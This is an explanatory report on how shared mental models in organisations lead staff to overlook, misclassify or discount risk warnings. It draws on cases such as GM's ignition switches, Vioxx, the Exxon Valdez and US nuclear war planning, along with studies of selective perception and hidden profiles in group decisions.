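# How organisational mental models filter risk information in engineering and AI safety teams

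## What does it mean for an organisation's mental model to filter risk information?

Engineering organisations rely on their staff to recognise signs of danger, such as an odd instrument reading, a customer's complaint or an unexpected test result. Inquiries into major accidents have often found that such signs had been present for years and that competent people had seen some of them without acting. This happens partly because people who work together come to share a picture of the system, which affects what they look for and how they interpret strange events. Sociologists and management researchers have studied the problem since the 1970s, mainly in industries such as oil, aviation and spaceflight. It now also concerns AI safety, the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, where technical teams have to judge which kinds of evidence count as a warning.

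A mental model is a person's or group's working picture of how a system behaves and what can go wrong with it. A mechanic who expects a pump to vibrate before it fails has one, and so does a maintenance department that plans its inspections around that expectation. Sensemaking is how people work out together what an ambiguous event means. The psychologist Karl Weick brought the idea into the study of organisations, and *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes it as turning circumstances into a situation that people can put into words and act on. *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) gives the case of two F-15 pilots who shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, who studied the incident, shifted from asking why the pilots had decided to fire to asking what they had taken the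 helicopters to be. Weick adds that people tend to favour the interpretation of an event that least disturbs their existing beliefs, which can cause an organisation to lose information that conflicts with its mental model.

Lynn Eden's term "organisational frame" is broader than a mental model. It means an organisation's settled way of choosing problems, representing them and deciding what counts as a solution. A shared mental model filters risk information when it leads people to overlook the information, misclassify it, discount it or keep it to themselves.

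### A model that nobody chose

An organisation's mental model consists of the overlapping mental models of its staff, together with the training courses, job descriptions, forms and software that earlier staff designed around their own models. Newcomers inherit all of this with the job. Staff's models may overlap only slightly, since in Weick's account shared experience only has to be "sufficient for coordinated action". In *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, the sociologist Freudenburg (1992) quotes a retired supervising engineer who said of a large plant that "nobody but God Almighty really knows how the whole thing fits together".

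Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, use the example of a company that makes room fans to explain how this happens. The company sets up a motor group and a blade group and has them meet every week, because its engineers have learned that motor and blade affect each other. The controller's designers learn that they need to know the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials, so they stop asking about materials. Eventually people follow these habits without thinking about them, and may not know why they work. In a real case from the 1970s, one carmaker's body engineers had traditional methods that worked perfectly well with ordinary steel, though no one knew quite why. When they used those methods to design a bonnet in a new, thinner, high-strength steel, it shook with the engine's vibrations in testing.

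Forms can preserve a judgement in the same way. In the early 2000s General Motors (GM) sold cars in which the ignition key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, stalling the engine and cutting the power steering and power brakes. Staff opened an entry for the problem in GM's problem-tracking system and marked it as a non-safety issue, according to the company's later internal investigation, led by the lawyer Anton Valukas and quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group. People at GM generally believed that a driver could steer a stalled car to the side of the road, and the entry passed that belief on to later readers.

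### Four ways to lose a warning

Sometimes nobody notices the filtering. Suppose the motor group in the fan company switches to a casing that sheds heat badly. The controller designers receive the change notice, check torque and power, find both unchanged and move on without thinking they have ignored a warning.

In other cases people notice the sign and put it in a harmless category, as at GM. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the Valukas findings describes engineers who knew all about the stalls but did not consider them a safety issue. Those who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" also stopped the airbags from deploying. GM committees then debated whether any of the possible fixes was cost-effective, a natural question once the stalls had been misclassified as a nuisance.

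People can also classify a warning correctly and still give it too little weight. Suppose an operator reports that a pump sounds wrong. The engineer on duty records a possible bearing failure, finds the vibration readings normal and concludes that operators often imagine such noises. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, calls this "risk denial" and gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller made by the drug company Merck. In 2000 a trial run by Merck found that patients on Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on naproxen, a competing drug. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found twice the risk with Vioxx as with a placebo, which could not have had the protective effect Merck claimed for naproxen. Merck's chief scientist had earlier told colleagues by e-mail that the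 risks "are clearly there", so a shared model may explain only part of the delay.

Finally, the person who has the information may not pass it on. Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure* (2023) mentions a control-room supervisor who is distracted at the end of a shift and fails to tell the incoming supervisor something critical. This is filtering, rather than just a lapse of attention, if the handover form has no line for the information or the supervisor believes it is another department's business. Freudenburg recounts the crash of Air New Zealand flight 901, a sightseeing trip that flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica and killed 257 people. The airline's navigation section had changed the destination coordinates in the aircraft's computer, but it was nobody's job to tell the pilots, who still had the old coordinates from their briefing.

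### How warnings pile up

The British sociologist Barry Turner developed the first general theory of such losses. He compared the public inquiries into three disasters in a 1976 article and published the book *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. According to Choo, Turner analysed 84 accident reports that the British government had published over eleven years. *Barry Turner*, a review of this work, describes a sequence that starts with accepted beliefs about a hazard and matching precautions. An incubation period follows, in which events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them, until a trigger exposes the gap. Turner traced the misreading to several causes, including fixed beliefs, a "decoy" problem that draws attention from a bigger one, disregard of complaints from outsiders, and reluctance to fear the worst. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* repeats a summary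 of Turner's reasons that includes information that does not fit the organisation's existing categories. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later described a related process, the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually redefine a departure from expected performance as acceptable because no disaster has followed.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, pointed out an obvious weakness in the theory. Investigators examine the systems that failed and leave out similar ones that did not, so an organisation that misread just as many signs but had no disaster never gets an inquiry. Turner's reports can therefore show what disasters have in common, but not how often the same conditions cause no harm. Turner also warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

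Lee Clarke, also a sociologist, worked closer to the event. On 24 March 1989 the supertanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and lost nearly 11 million gallons (about 260,000 barrels) of oil. For *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke spent ten days in Alaska that July, interviewing officials and collecting documents. Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, was mainly responsible for the first response. Its contingency plan had a scenario for a spill nearly as large, 200,000 barrels, but assumed seas below five feet, winds of five knots and flawless communication between all the agencies. By the third day of the spill the wind was blowing at 70 miles an hour. Alyeska and the other responders needed nearly 500,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into fine particles, and had 4,000.

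Clarke's explanation is the disqualification heuristic, experts' habit of screening out information that contradicts their belief that a system is safe and emphasising information that supports it. In Alaska, the supporting information was twelve years without a major accident. When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard of the spill, the response was that it was impossible because "we have the perfect system".

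Clarke infers the heuristic mostly from what the Alaskan organisations failed to prepare for, and one detail fits it badly. State regulators had insisted on the large scenario, apparently over strong objections from Alyeska, so at least some people had the danger in mind. A company that wanted to save money would also have written much the same plan. Clarke rejects this "greed explanation" as inadequate because the state's environment department had approved the plan and the Coast Guard had cut back its own monitoring of ships. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the state had its own financial interest in oil, which supplied 85% of its budget.

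Freudenburg argued that such habits are likely to make a formal risk assessment understate the real risk. Analysts tend to assume that an organisation will run as its plans describe, but in Freudenburg's view only a tiny fraction of organisations come close to that.

Part of the problem is that information gets lost as it moves up the chain of command. Suppose, generously, that what a specialist knows about an issue has a correlation of 0.7 with what their supervisor knows, where 1 would be a perfect match. If every link is the same, the correlation falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 over two links and to about 0.08 over seven. The 0.7 is an unmeasured illustration. The multiplication also assumes that each manager learns only from the person directly below, which is no longer true if an engineer phones a director. Still, this loss explains how senior managers can be unaware of a danger even when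 nobody has hidden it, and bad news probably gets through less well than the average piece of information.

Time has a similar effect, which Freudenburg calls the atrophy of vigilance. When nothing goes wrong, safety work looks superfluous and managers cut it, until an accident shows that they cut too much. Alyeska disbanded its emergency response team in 1982, and from 1984 the Coast Guard reduced its radar staff at Valdez from 60 to 36. Risk estimates are also checked unevenly, because an oil company can pay scientists to find errors that make a risk look too high, while few citizens' groups can afford even one scientist to find errors that make it look too low. Freudenburg does not quantify the combined distortion.

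### A worked example of discounting

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of faults of a certain kind are serious. An engineer sends in a report of a sort that is ten times likelier if the fault is serious than if it is harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, multiplies the odds by that factor:

- Before the report, the odds of a serious fault are 2 to 98.
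- A team that gives the report a weight of ten gets odds of 20 to 98, which is a chance of 20/118, or about 17%.
- A team that treats the same report as only twice as likely gets odds of 4 to 98, which is a chance of 4/102, or about 4%.

Both teams investigate when they put the chance of a serious fault above 10%, so only the first team acts. An outsider would find no negligence or secrecy in the second team, whose members read the report and doubled their estimate because of it. To pass 10%, they would have needed to give the report a weight of about five and a half.

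The second team is wrong only if the report deserved the greater weight. If such reports are only twice as common when there is a serious fault as when there isn't, 4% is the correct answer, and the first team will find nothing serious in about 24 of every 25 cases it investigates.

Two variations on this example show how a team can fail to act during an incubation period. Three independent reports with a weight of two each would raise the second team's estimate to 14% if someone combined them. If the team closes each report before the next arrives, it starts again from 2% every time and never acts. The starting estimate also matters, because a team that gives a single report its full weight of ten, but believes that only one such fault in 500 is serious, reaches about 2%.

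### Why organisations filter, and what else explains an ignored warning

No organisation could investigate everything it hears. Henderson and Clark describe a constant barrage of information, and they regard filters as efficient because staff do not have to rebuild them each time. Turner suggests that organisations achieve coordination by getting decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". Although Clarke criticises Alyeska, he accepts that routines make organisations good at some things and bad at others. His own university, for example, found parking for most of its 35,000 students and its staff, but getting a refund from it took more effort than the money was worth. A filter becomes dangerous when the system it was built for changes, as the bonnet designers found when the steel changed.

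Organisations can ignore warnings for reasons other than their mental models. Managers under commercial pressure may understand a danger but put the schedule or the budget first. Staff may understand it but be afraid to speak. Someone may conceal it. Or the evidence may have been weak, and the people who set it aside may have judged it correctly at the time.

Several of these explanations partly fit the GM case. CBS News reported that the company rejected fixes as too costly, which looks like commercial pressure, although Valukas attributed the attention to cost to the failure to see a safety defect. There is also some evidence of concealment. According to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), a draft service bulletin said that the cars could "stall", but the version that GM sent to dealers and the federal regulator in December 2005 left the word out. Valukas found that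 GM generally avoided it in bulletins as a "hot" word that might suggest the need for a recall. Staff who avoided the word for that reason had some idea of what it implied. According to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that the investigation had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts and no employee who traded safety against cost, but she was speaking for the company under investigation. Weak evidence is the least convincing explanation, because a Wisconsin state trooper, Keith Young, came closer to the cause than GM's own staff had. He examined the wreck of a 2006 crash that had killed two teenagers and found the switch in the "accessory" position and the airbags undeployed.

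Fear is harder to find in documents, since people who keep quiet leave little trace. Freudenburg describes an engineer who fears a problem that has a 70% chance of never happening. Speaking up risks a superior's anger, and most of the time it will also look like a false alarm. Researchers on sensemaking may have paid this too little attention, since Schildt notes that the effects of power on sensemaking remain poorly understood. Turner had noticed the issue, and wrote that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise and which precautions they think necessary. Where that happens, fear and the shared model reinforce each other, because the people who could correct the model have the most to lose by trying.

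## Do specialists notice mainly what their own field prepares them to see?

Accident inquiries are a poor guide to what people noticed at the time, because the investigators already know the outcome. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) describe how an observer who knows that the result was bad looks for the wrong action that produced it, then for a flawed analysis behind the action, then for an inaccurate perception behind the analysis, and feels sure of finding each one. Experiments avoid this problem when everyone reads the same material and nobody knows the outcome, because any differences in what people pick out must then come from the readers.

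Starbuck and Milliken also split perception into noticing and sensemaking, and suggest that noticing may matter at least as much as sensemaking for solving problems. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, since people do both at once. Most of the experiments on specialists have the same difficulty.

### Twenty-three executives and a steel company

*Selective Perception* (Dearborn and Simon, 1958) started this line of research. In the experiment, 23 executives from one large manufacturing company, who were taking a company training course, read a business-school case of about 10,000 words on the Castengo Steel Company, a medium-sized maker of seamless steel tubes. The case gave plenty of facts about the firm and its industry but very little evaluation. Before the class discussed it, each executive wrote down the company's most important problem, the one a new president should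 deal with first.

| Department | Executives | Named sales | Named unclear organisation | Named human relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Production | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Accounting | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Five of the six sales executives (83%) named sales, compared with five of the other 17 (29%). The three people who named human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department. Nobody stood to gain from the answer, and the instructor had occasionally reminded the class to think like the head of the company. Dearborn and Simon concluded that the executives had absorbed their departments' concerns so thoroughly that they applied them even when they had no reason to.

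With so few people, the result is suggestive at best. If department made no difference to which ten of the 23 executives named sales, five or more of those ten would be sales executives about 3.5% of the time. The answers also fit the theory only loosely, since production executives mostly named the organisation rather than production, and three of the four accountants named sales. Dearborn and Simon pointed out that these three accountants had jobs analysing the profitability of products. That explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the answers, and a similar one could probably be found for most combinations of department and problem.

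A more basic difficulty is that Dearborn and Simon's question, which asks for a single problem, can't distinguish an executive who never noticed a problem from one who noticed it and ranked it second. Suppose a sales manager and a production manager both spot the same five problems in the case, and each ranks the one closest to their own department first. They would give different answers to the question, even though they would name the same problems if asked for five.

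### What changed when managers could name more problems

Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity and selective perception*, repeated and extended Dearborn and Simon's experiment. Unlike them, he found that managers' careers did not confine them to the problems of their own field. Dearborn and Simon had recorded only each executive's current department, while Walsh measured managers' entire work histories and their belief structures, which are roughly what this report calls mental models. He then used three measures of how the managers handled information in an ill-structured decision, one in which it is unclear what the problem is.

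Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, systematically replicated both studies to find out why they disagreed. They attributed the disagreement to differences in procedure. Dearborn and Simon had asked managers for one problem, while Walsh had let them name several, and managers perceived more broadly when encouraged to identify more problems. At least part of the departmental bias that Dearborn and Simon found therefore lay in which problems managers put first.

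Many engineering forms and meetings call for a single answer. If reviewers ask each specialist for the biggest risk, each will tend to name one from their own field, even if they could all have listed the others. Full lists would be more useful, although they would take longer to read.

Walsh and others had expected experience to shape a manager's beliefs, and those beliefs to shape what the manager perceives. Beyer and colleagues also found in their replication that belief structure did not provide this link. Either the expected link is wrong or the researchers' measure missed the beliefs that matter, which is quite likely when those beliefs are habits that people have stopped thinking about, like those of Henderson and Clark's fan designers. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that mental models filter information, because the replication tested that mechanism directly.

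Where Beyer and colleagues did find effects of experience, more experience in an area mostly went with perceiving less of something, rather than with perceiving more problems of one's own kind. They call this "selective imperception". It would fit a theory of lost warnings, since warnings are usually lost because somebody didn't look, and it may describe specialists better than the popular idea that everyone sees their own department everywhere.

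Studies outside the classroom give little support to a simple link between career and perception. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional Background as A Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception*, found that the functional areas executives had worked in did not affect which changes they perceived in their organisations' environments. Stimpert and Duhaime (2008), in *How Influential is Experience?*, surveyed top managers of large diversified firms about how to run such firms. They identified three broad sets of beliefs, but found no association between those beliefs and the managers' careers. One explanation they discuss is that executives can draw different lessons from much the same experience.

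These results do not apply straightforwardly to engineers. People who reach the top of a diversified firm have usually dealt with many departments on the way, and boards may choose them for their breadth. A structural engineer with twenty years of experience has had far less reason to learn what an electrical fault looks like. Dearborn and Simon's executives may also have shown a stronger effect because they were going back to their departments after the course. People's current responsibilities could affect what they notice more than the work they did ten years ago, and a measure of a whole career would not separate the two.

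### Looking straight at something and missing it

Dearborn and Simon's executives read a case that someone else had already put into words. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested noticing more directly in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*. They asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small round spots that can be a sign of cancer. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it, although eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

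The experiment is evidence that people miss what they are not looking for, and only indirectly evidence about specialists. The researchers gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla either, so training does not seem to be what made the radiologists miss it. If anything, the radiologists did slightly better. Specialism matters because it determines what people look for all day. A controller designer who checks every change notice for torque and power is doing something similar to a radiologist searching for nodules. Abolishing the search would not help, since a radiologist who gave every patch of the scan equal attention would presumably find fewer nodules.

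### How a group can hold the answer and miss it

Groups make most engineering decisions, and their members could make up for each other's blind spots by sharing what they know. Psychologists test how well this works with a hidden profile, a task in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that are each known to just one member.

Here is an invented example. Three engineers have to choose between two pumps, and all the advantages count equally.

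| Who | Known advantages of pump A | Known advantages of pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engineer | Cheap; spare parts in stock | Runs cooler |
| Electrical engineer | Cheap; spare parts in stock | Draws less current |
| Maintenance engineer | Cheap; spare parts in stock | Leaks less |
| All three together | Two advantages | Three advantages |

Each engineer arrives at the meeting knowing the same two advantages of pump A and a different advantage of pump B, and so prefers A. If they compare only their preferences, they agree and can order pump A within a minute. If they compare facts instead, they find three advantages of B against two of A and should choose B. Researchers run the same task with other groups in which every member gets all the facts. Because both sets of groups have the same facts in total, any difference between their choices comes from how the facts were distributed.

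Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose a student president from three fictional candidates, one of whom clearly had the best full record. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When the researchers divided the information about the candidate's strengths among the members, about 18% did. Roughly the same percentage of individual members had preferred the best candidate before the discussion, so talking gained the groups practically nothing.

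*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned two standard deviations more common facts than unique ones, a very large gap for psychology. If the counts follow a bell curve, the average group's count for common facts would be higher than about 98% of groups' counts for unique ones. Groups with a hidden profile were also eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed groups. If that figure is a ratio of odds, the usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes, about a third of hidden-profile groups would solve a task that 80% of fully informed groups solve.

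The meta-analysis also found that groups made better decisions when they discussed a larger share of the unique facts available to them. It made no difference whether they talked face to face or through computers.

### Why people discuss what everyone already knows

Facts that everyone in a meeting knows come up more often than facts only one person knows, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know. A fact known only to the maintenance engineer then has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact known to all three engineers has a 66% chance, because the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If six people all know it, the chance rises to 88%, while a fact known to one person stays at 30%. Adding people to a meeting can therefore widen the gap even if none of them is biased.

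In the pump example, the three engineers see the full case for pump B only if all three unique facts come up. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%.

Real discussions show the same pattern. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989), in *Information Sampling in Structured and Unstructured Discussions*, recorded discussions in groups of three and six students. On average, the groups discussed 46% of the facts that everyone had and 18% of the facts that only one member had. The difference was larger in the groups of six.

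There is also a social reason, which is that when somebody mentions a fact the others already know, they can confirm it and everyone feels well informed. *Mutual Enhancement* (Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman, 1999) found that people rated both themselves and their partners as more capable when they had exchanged information that both already held. Someone who raises a fact that only they know gets no such confirmation, and in a technical team the others may be unable to check it.

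Mentioning the fact may not be enough, either. In *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested people individually, without a group discussion. They gave each person part of the information, let them form a preference, and then gave them the rest. Many people still kept to the inferior option because they judged the facts that supported their first choice to be more believable and more important. Similarly, the maintenance engineer might tell the others that pump A leaks more and hear that all pumps leak a bit. The others would then be discounting the information even though nobody had withheld it. More discussion would not obviously fix this, although researchers have found some techniques that help groups to pool and use what they know.

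### Alberta's engineers and the climate

The subjects in all these experiments could at least accept the others' facts as true, but professionals sometimes deny that the people bringing a warning are experts at all. Lefsrud and Meyer (2013) give an example in *Risk Management Approach Could Motivate Climate Change Action*, which summarises their 2007 survey of professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry. They chose these professions because their members dominate that industry and influence what governments and think tanks say about climate change.

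The full paper, *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012), draws on 1,077 responses. Lefsrud and Meyer used them to reconstruct how each respondent explained climate change, what they thought people should do about it, and who they considered an expert. They then sorted the respondents into five groups.

| Group | Share | View of the cause | View of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Supporters | 36% | Accept the UN climate panel's findings | Support mandatory action |
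| Natural Fatalists | 24% | Doubt that humans are responsible | Think all regulation is ineffective |
| Anthropogenic Fatalists | 17% | Accept human causes in principle, but think all the information is biased | Doubt that action would work |
| Economic Optimizers | 10% | Not much concerned with the cause | Oppose action because of its cost |
| Regulation Activists | 5% | Doubt that the panel's models are accurate | Want regulation and enforcement |

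The shares add up to 92%. Over 99% of respondents agreed that the climate was changing, so almost all had noticed it. They disagreed about what kind of problem it was, which makes this case more like that of GM's engineers, who knew about the stalling cars, than that of the radiologists who missed a gorilla.

The Natural Fatalists denied that climate scientists were doing real science. They considered the field fraudulent, dismissed the UN panel's work as "science fiction", and believed "good science" would eventually win. In the previous section's worked example, this is like giving every report a weight of one. Someone who believes that climate scientists would announce a danger whether or not it existed learns nothing about the danger from further announcements, however many there are. The Anthropogenic Fatalists reached a similar position by treating all the existing information as biased.

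Not everyone did this. The Kyoto Supporters, the largest group, stressed fraternity and collaboration and did not challenge the expertise of colleagues who were less inclined to act, so they left the smaller group's account of who counts as an expert mostly unopposed. The Regulation Activists had their own doubts about the models but still wanted regulation, which shows that doubting outside experts doesn't have to lead to inaction. Engineers in particular are used to guarding against dangers they are unsure about. Lefsrud and Meyer note that engineers had already revised Canada's building codes to allow for climate risks.

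### Is it the frame or the salary?

One objection is that oil companies pay many of these people. Over 60% of the top oil and gas executives in the sample were Natural Fatalists or Economic Optimizers, compared with 34% of all respondents. Fewer than 20% were Kyoto Supporters or Regulation Activists, compared with 41% overall. We would expect this pattern if people tend to believe what their employer needs them to believe.

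It is also what one would expect if the industry's shared model caused the doubt, since senior executives have usually had the longest to absorb it. Geologists also have a professional reason for doubt, because they are trained on rocks that record large changes in climate from long before humans existed. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who is worried about carbon emissions may avoid a career in oil or leave before reaching the top. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

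A useful study would compare geologists who went into oil with geologists of the same training who went into other work, such as groundwater, and would measure their views before they started. If the two groups began with similar views and later diverged, the employer or the industry's way of thinking would be responsible. If both groups stayed equally sceptical, their training would be the more likely cause. The study still couldn't separate the effect of the employer's interest from that of the industry's way of thinking, and the geologists themselves probably don't separate the two.

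Self-interest is not the whole explanation, since the Kyoto Supporters were the largest group in professions that depended heavily on oil. The Economic Optimizers openly opposed intervention because of its cost. It would be odd to call this filtering, because they had weighed the costs and one can argue with them about the numbers. The Natural Fatalists are harder to persuade with evidence, whatever first led them to their position.

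Dearborn and Simon's experiment better separates the effect of people's field from that of their interests, because the executives' salaries did not depend on what was wrong with the Castengo Steel Company. But it involved only 23 people. The Alberta survey had nearly fifty times as many and concerned a real danger, but respondents' interests may also have shaped their answers. Participation was voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to respond, so the exact share in each group is less reliable than the finding that the groups exist.

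### From written cases to engineers at work

Whoever wrote the steel company case had already chosen which events to mention, so readers had little left to notice. An engineer in a plant, by contrast, may have to pick out a slight change in a sound from everything else that is going on. Dearborn and Simon's experiment and its replications are therefore mainly evidence about how people weigh information they have been given. The effect that survives the later tests is fairly modest: people tend to put their own field's problem first when they can name only one. These experiments provide little evidence about whether specialists overlook raw signals outside their field more often than other people do.

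How well specialists learn what to notice probably depends on the feedback they get. Starbuck and Milliken compare executives with baseball batters, who see the result of each swing at once and can practise until they perceive the ball well. Executives may wait years for a result that has several causes, and they learn mostly in quiet periods, although their skills are tested when conditions change suddenly. Engineers are somewhere in between. They get quick feedback on everyday faults, such as worn bearings, but almost none on rare disasters, such as explosions, so their sense of what to ignore may be excellent for everyday faults but untested for disasters.

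The evidence on sharing is much stronger, and it extends beyond students. In *Diagnosing Groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) studied medical teams made up of a resident, an intern and a medical student. They showed the members of each team different versions of a videotaped patient interview, then asked the team to diagnose the patient. Teams were more likely to discuss facts that all three members had seen than facts that only one had seen, and they brought up the shared facts earlier. The residents, who led the teams, repeated unshared facts more and more as the discussion went on, which suggests that an experienced leader can partly offset the team's focus on shared facts.

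Engineers have some advantages over students in a laboratory. They usually know who the specialist is, they can look things up after the meeting, and they care about the result. But they also have managers and deadlines. Starbuck and Milliken cite research showing that people in hierarchies pay more attention to messages from superiors than from subordinates, whereas four students choosing an imaginary president are equals. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

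Laboratory studies differ most from the workplace in the design of the task. Psychologists build a hidden profile so that the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer. In most ordinary decisions, the shared facts probably point to the right answer, and hearing the rest would make the team only a little more confident. Nobody seems to have measured how often engineering teams face a real hidden profile. Measuring this would be difficult because a team that fails to pool its facts can't tell that it faced one.

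## How can an expert organisation fail to study a danger?

Unlike a group with a hidden profile, whose members together hold all the facts they need but don't share them, the planners of US nuclear war lacked knowledge they needed. They knew from Hiroshima that nuclear weapons set cities on fire, but for decades they had no accepted way to predict how much a fire would destroy. Most of the research had gone into blast, so their war plans counted blast damage and left fire out.

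*Whole World on Fire* (Eden, 2003) reconstructs how this happened from declassified documents and interviews. Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear planning at Stanford University, attributes it to the planners' organisational frame, which centred on blast. The frame lasted because experts built it into what Eden calls knowledge-laden routines. These are procedures, such as looking up a number in a damage manual, that let people use expert knowledge without having it themselves and repeat an old decision without knowing that anyone made it.

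### How far the fire reaches

A nuclear explosion over a city starts a huge number of fires at once. They merge and heat an enormous volume of air. As this air rises, it draws in cooler air from the edges at hurricane force, which feeds the fire further. Physicists call the result a mass fire, commonly known as a firestorm. The great fires of London and Chicago were line fires, which start in one place and spread. Eden notes in a 2005 article for the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* that the 15-kiloton bomb dropped on Hiroshima burned out 4.4 square miles within hours.

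Eden writes that for weapons of about 100 kilotons or more, fire damage would usually extend two to five times as far as blast damage. Area grows with the square of distance, so the fire would cover 4 to 25 times as much area. Her main example is a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents, reports her estimate that the bomb would set 40 to 65 square miles alight.

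As nuclear weapons get bigger, the range of their heat grows faster than the range of their blast. Postol (1986), in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, explains that blast energy fills a volume, so the range of a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of the weapon's yield. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so its range grows with the square root of the yield, or somewhat more slowly because air absorbs some of the heat. A 300-kiloton weapon has 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so its blast reaches about 2.7 times as far, while in perfectly clear air its heat would reach about 4.5 times as far. A method of predicting damage that ignored fire would therefore have become less accurate as weapons grew, even if it had worked fairly well for the first bombs.

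### From precision bombing to the damage manual

Before the Second World War, American air officers came to favour precision bombing, which meant destroying particular factories, bridges and bases with high explosive. The British put more faith in burning whole districts. The American doctrine led the staff who studied targets to focus on how much explosive it takes to wreck a given structure, though American crews still went on to burn Tokyo and other Japanese cities.

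After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey sent teams to Hiroshima and Nagasaki with instructions to measure the blast damage from the atomic bombs. The physicist Harold Brode, who later reviewed their reports, recalls in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that the teams recorded the fire damage in detail but in several places were annoyed that it got in the way of assessing the blast. So the government had good evidence about fire almost from the start, in reports written to assess blast.

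Civil engineers are the obvious people to hire if the problem is what pressure does to walls and girders. The targeting staff recruited very good ones, including Nathan Newmark of the University of Illinois, but Brode says they brought in no comparable experts on fire. Brode himself spent the first few decades of his career on blast.

Research money also went to studying blast rather than fire. For a nuclear test in Nevada on 17 March 1953, the testers built a wooden house, later famous from photographs of its destruction, and made it highly fire-resistant. Postol lists the precautions they took with houses of this kind, which included white paint to reflect the heat, metal venetian blinds, and no gas or electricity. This was sensible experimental design, since nobody can measure what a shock wave does to a house that is burning down. But it also meant that planners learned little about how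 an ordinary furnished house would burn, even though these were some of the most expensive experiments ever run.

By the early 1950s, analysts in Air Force intelligence had turned the results into the Vulnerability Number system, which rated targets by their resistance to blast. Planners used these ratings to work out how likely a weapon was to destroy a target. The system predicted blast damage well, and Eden calls it a significant achievement. But it had no comparable rating for fire, so a planner who followed the procedure would leave fire out without deciding to.

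### The objections of 1960

Some people did notice the danger. In 1952 analysts at Project RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city should be expected to cause a firestorm up to four miles out. Burr notes that senior officials, including President Truman, received briefings on the study.

The omission came up again in 1960, when a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff produced the first unified US plan for nuclear war. Three senior officials objected within a few weeks. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, thought the planners might be overestimating the number of weapons required by considering only blast. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told President Eisenhower that the planners had neglected fire and that the plan would lead to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy,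 wrote that it was "certain that there will be many firestorms".

The planning staff answered in June 1961 with a study of damage criteria, which the government has released with large parts removed. The staff concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur", and gave Nagasaki as an example of a nuclear attack without one. Eden and the physicist Theodore Postol maintain that Nagasaki did have a mass fire, which the sides of its valley channelled uphill like a chimney.

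Gates, Kistiakowsky and Burke were powerful, but they failed to change anything. Gates and Kistiakowsky had little time to follow up because they left office with Eisenhower in January 1961. Burke had also fought against the creation of the planning staff, which the head of the Air Force's bomber command directed, so his complaint would have been easy to dismiss as Navy politics. Their belief about fire was well founded, but none of them could offer a working method for calculating fire damage, while the planners already had a number for blast.

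This step matters most in Eden's account. Planners had no method for predicting fire because hardly anyone had worked on one, but they assumed that fire itself could not be predicted. As she writes in the American Physical Society article, "what could not be predicted seemed inherently unpredictable". That belief made it seem pointless to fund the research that might have disproved it.

### What it costs to count an uncertain effect as zero

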